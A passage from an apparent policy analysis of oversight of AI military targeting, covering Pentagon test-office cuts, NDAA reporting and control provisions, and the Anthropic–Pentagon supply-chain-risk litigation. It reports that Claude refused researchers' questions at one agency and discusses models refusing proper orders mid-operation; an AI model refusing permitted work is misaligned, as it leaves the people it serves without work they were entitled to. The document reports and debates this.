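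The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can delay a major weapons programme. The director oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions, and federal law generally bars full production until the director has reported on them. A bad report does not forbid the purchase, but it gives Congress and the Secretary a reason to delay it. This power is less useful against targeting software than against a missile, because software has no production line to stop and its supplier may change it every month.

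The office is also shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, calling some of its functions redundant. According to Liang, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, although Congress can refuse. The armed services' own testing is a fair reason not to pay for everything twice, but a service that has spent years on a program wants it to pass, and its testers may share the developers' assumptions. A test with planted target files, for instance, would be more convincing if someone outside the command prepared the files.

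### What Congress has done and might do

Congress has far more power than the auditors. It can forbid a use of AI, attach conditions to it or refuse to pay for it, but so far it has mostly asked for reports. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes several new reporting duties in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. If the Pentagon waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon because of an urgent military need, it must notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain why. Notice of a waiver issued on the first day of the Iran campaign could therefore have reached Congress after US forces had struck roughly 10,000 targets. Maven would not have needed a waiver because it is not a weapon.

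Another section of the act, more relevant to decision support, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. That should include Maven but could leave out a specialised tool that a targeting cell of 20 people uses every day. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no performance thresholds, so a system could do badly in the assessment and stay in use.

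Reports are a better check when writing them makes officials look closely at their own programmes. In June, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described loading his papers into an AI tool to draft an annual report to Congress. It took five hours instead of 200, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Losing those hours does no harm if they were spent copying figures between documents, although people who assemble a report by hand sometimes discover that the figures don't agree.

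The Senate committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further, requiring that people can supervise the systems it covers, intervene and take manual control. Operators would have to get adequate monitoring data. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses, which might reveal that the same kind of error keeps recurring at different commands. Part of this testing and checking would fall to the test office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut.

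The only outright ban Liang describes in the bill is on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. AI could therefore still recommend which cities or bases to attack, as long as a person decided on the launch. The House version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves it to work out the details.

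The bill is not yet law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version 216 to 212 in July, but an attempt to start debate in the Senate failed 50 to 46. Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November. If Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Congress starts again.

Supporters of stricter rules have some bargaining power because Democrats won both houses in November. Senator Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee, co-wrote the bill on which most of the committee's AI text is based. In terms of the agenda-control model, he has a fairly good fallback because he could write his own bill next year, so he need not accept a weak compromise in December. Waiting is still risky, since President Trump could veto that bill. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has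 also promised a new investigations subcommittee and more public testimony from senior officials. Members of the subcommittee could ask who set aside the alerts before Minab, which GAO's survey did not cover.

Several Democratic senators have proposed bills of their own. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. It would not affect the strikes that Maven recommends, because a person already authorises them. The govinfo text of another pending bill, S.4697, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. The word "or" makes this broader than most definitions, since a weapon system that only identified targets by itself would qualify. But the definition is still limited to weapon systems, and the Pentagon would presumably argue that a program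 on an analyst's screen is not one.

At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission can publicise an issue, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor.

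Congress may be delaying some AI programmes by accident. It has not passed a full defence budget for the year, and the temporary law that funds the Pentagon until 11 December generally forbids new programmes. Regardless of quality, a new targeting tool would have to wait, while an existing one could continue. The delay would also apply to new software that checks target records for schools.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

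A supplier can set limits in its contracts on how customers use its product, or it can decline to sell. The main test of this power is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The military began using Claude in connection with various operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

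Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted access for every lawful purpose. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

After the talks collapsed, on 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label normally given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the source for this account, called the government's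 record in support of these actions "slim".

Anthropic's refusal to change its terms did not stop the military from using Claude. The Pentagon required the company to keep providing it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and US forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war, which began the day after the talks failed.

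Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive required? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful, and retaliation for the company's speech | 25 September: designation upheld |
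| Effect | Permanent injunction against this designation | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the rulings can coexist because the laws define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Secretary could reasonably worry about a model that might not do what the military needed, though the court did not dispute that Anthropic had no bad motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would violate its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

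The evidence has weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later fixed the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, issue updates. Nearly every AI supplier could be a risk by that standard, although most have not told the Pentagon that an operation would break their terms.

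On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that the full court may reverse the panel's ruling.

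### Should a supplier have a veto?

The government's argument starts from accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter an essential technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. On this view, voters have no way to remove the supplier's chief executive if a refusal loses a battle, as they could a president who misuses AI.

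A refusal is most dangerous in the middle of an operation, for example if the model refuses to analyse images of a missile launcher that is about to fire. In the earlier calculation of the harms of review, this would count as a wrongful refusal of a good target, and the software, unlike an officer, could not be questioned afterwards. The Pentagon told the court it feared that such refusals could lead to deaths. Even people who like Anthropic's limits might not want every supplier to have the same power, since another company's executives could object to defending a particular ally.

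This argument is strong against letting a company shut off its model during a war, but much weaker against limits the buyer knows about before signing. If the Pentagon dislikes the terms, it can buy another model before any operation depends on this one. The argument also doesn't justify making a contractor drop Anthropic for work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic argued in February that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On that view, the company was withholding its product from a use for which it was unsafe. The government's side used a similar premise to reach the opposite conclusion. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An unpredictable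 model might refuse a proper order, which is a reason not to depend on it, but it might also attack the wrong building, which is a reason to keep a person in charge of it.

The company's other argument is about what happens to firms that say no. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it warns that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly suggests that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. Anthropic can probably afford the fight, since it went public in November valued at almost $2 trillion. A small company that makes most of its money from the Pentagon would be more likely to accept whatever terms it was offered.

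In practice, a supplier has a veto only if the military has no other supplier to turn to. Since December 2025 the Pentagon has offered its personnel AI tools through its own platform, starting with Google's. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026. The contract wording it published allows all lawful uses, but bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit depends on the Pentagon's own policy, which Trump has since ordered the department to update. If the new policy required less human control, the contract would too.

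Anthropic's refusal may change which model the military uses without changing what it does, much as Stimson's protection of Kyoto moved the bomb to another city. Replacing a model still takes time and may mean accepting a worse one for a while. If several leading suppliers insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon would find it much harder to avoid, but the government would also have more reason for its worry about private firms making military policy.

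### Would the limits cover decision support?

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that a ban on fully autonomous weapons implies that human approval is the main safeguard, even though the person approving may have no real grounds for judgment. She accepts software that only displays information for people to assess, but objects to systems that turn data into a ready-made target, because the operator sees a conclusion without the context the law requires.

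The two stated limits would do little in the fuel depot case. Claude could read thousands of intelligence reports, pick out the depot and draft the case for a strike. If a commander then clicked to approve, the strike would involve neither an autonomous weapon nor surveillance of Americans. Unnamed sources described this kind of use when they told Lyngaas that Claude had helped to flag targets in Iran. If they are right, the criticism is correct about the limits that Anthropic defended in public.

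Anthropic's full terms may be stricter. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company also forbids "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. A ban on battlefield management could cover much of what Maven does. But Michael was paraphrasing an opponent's terms in a television interview, and the military had by then used Claude in operations for about two years. Either the terms that applied to the Pentagon allowed much decision support, or nobody enforced them. Anthropic did say that a potential operation would violate its terms, which suggests that they had some force, though Steptoe's account does not identify the operation.

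Villar goes too far in treating approval of a software-generated target as empty in itself. When they could see the aircraft, the West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received, and an analyst who can open the photographs of the depot has a similar chance to disagree. Her criticism is much stronger when the commander sees only a label and a score. Keeping even a badly informed reviewer also has some value, because a command can give that person better information later.

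A contract that allowed a model to display information but not to propose targets would be hard to enforce. An analyst could ask the model which of 50 fuel depots was most likely to supply tanks, and the answer would effectively be a target proposal. If the model ran on a classified network that the supplier could not access, the supplier would probably never learn of the exchange.

Suppliers have more control over the product. A company could design it to show sources with their dates and any unresolved objections, without claiming a right to approve the operation. The commander would still make the decision, so the Pentagon would have less reason to call this a veto. The Pentagon could also ask for the same features in its contracts, whichever company it buys from.
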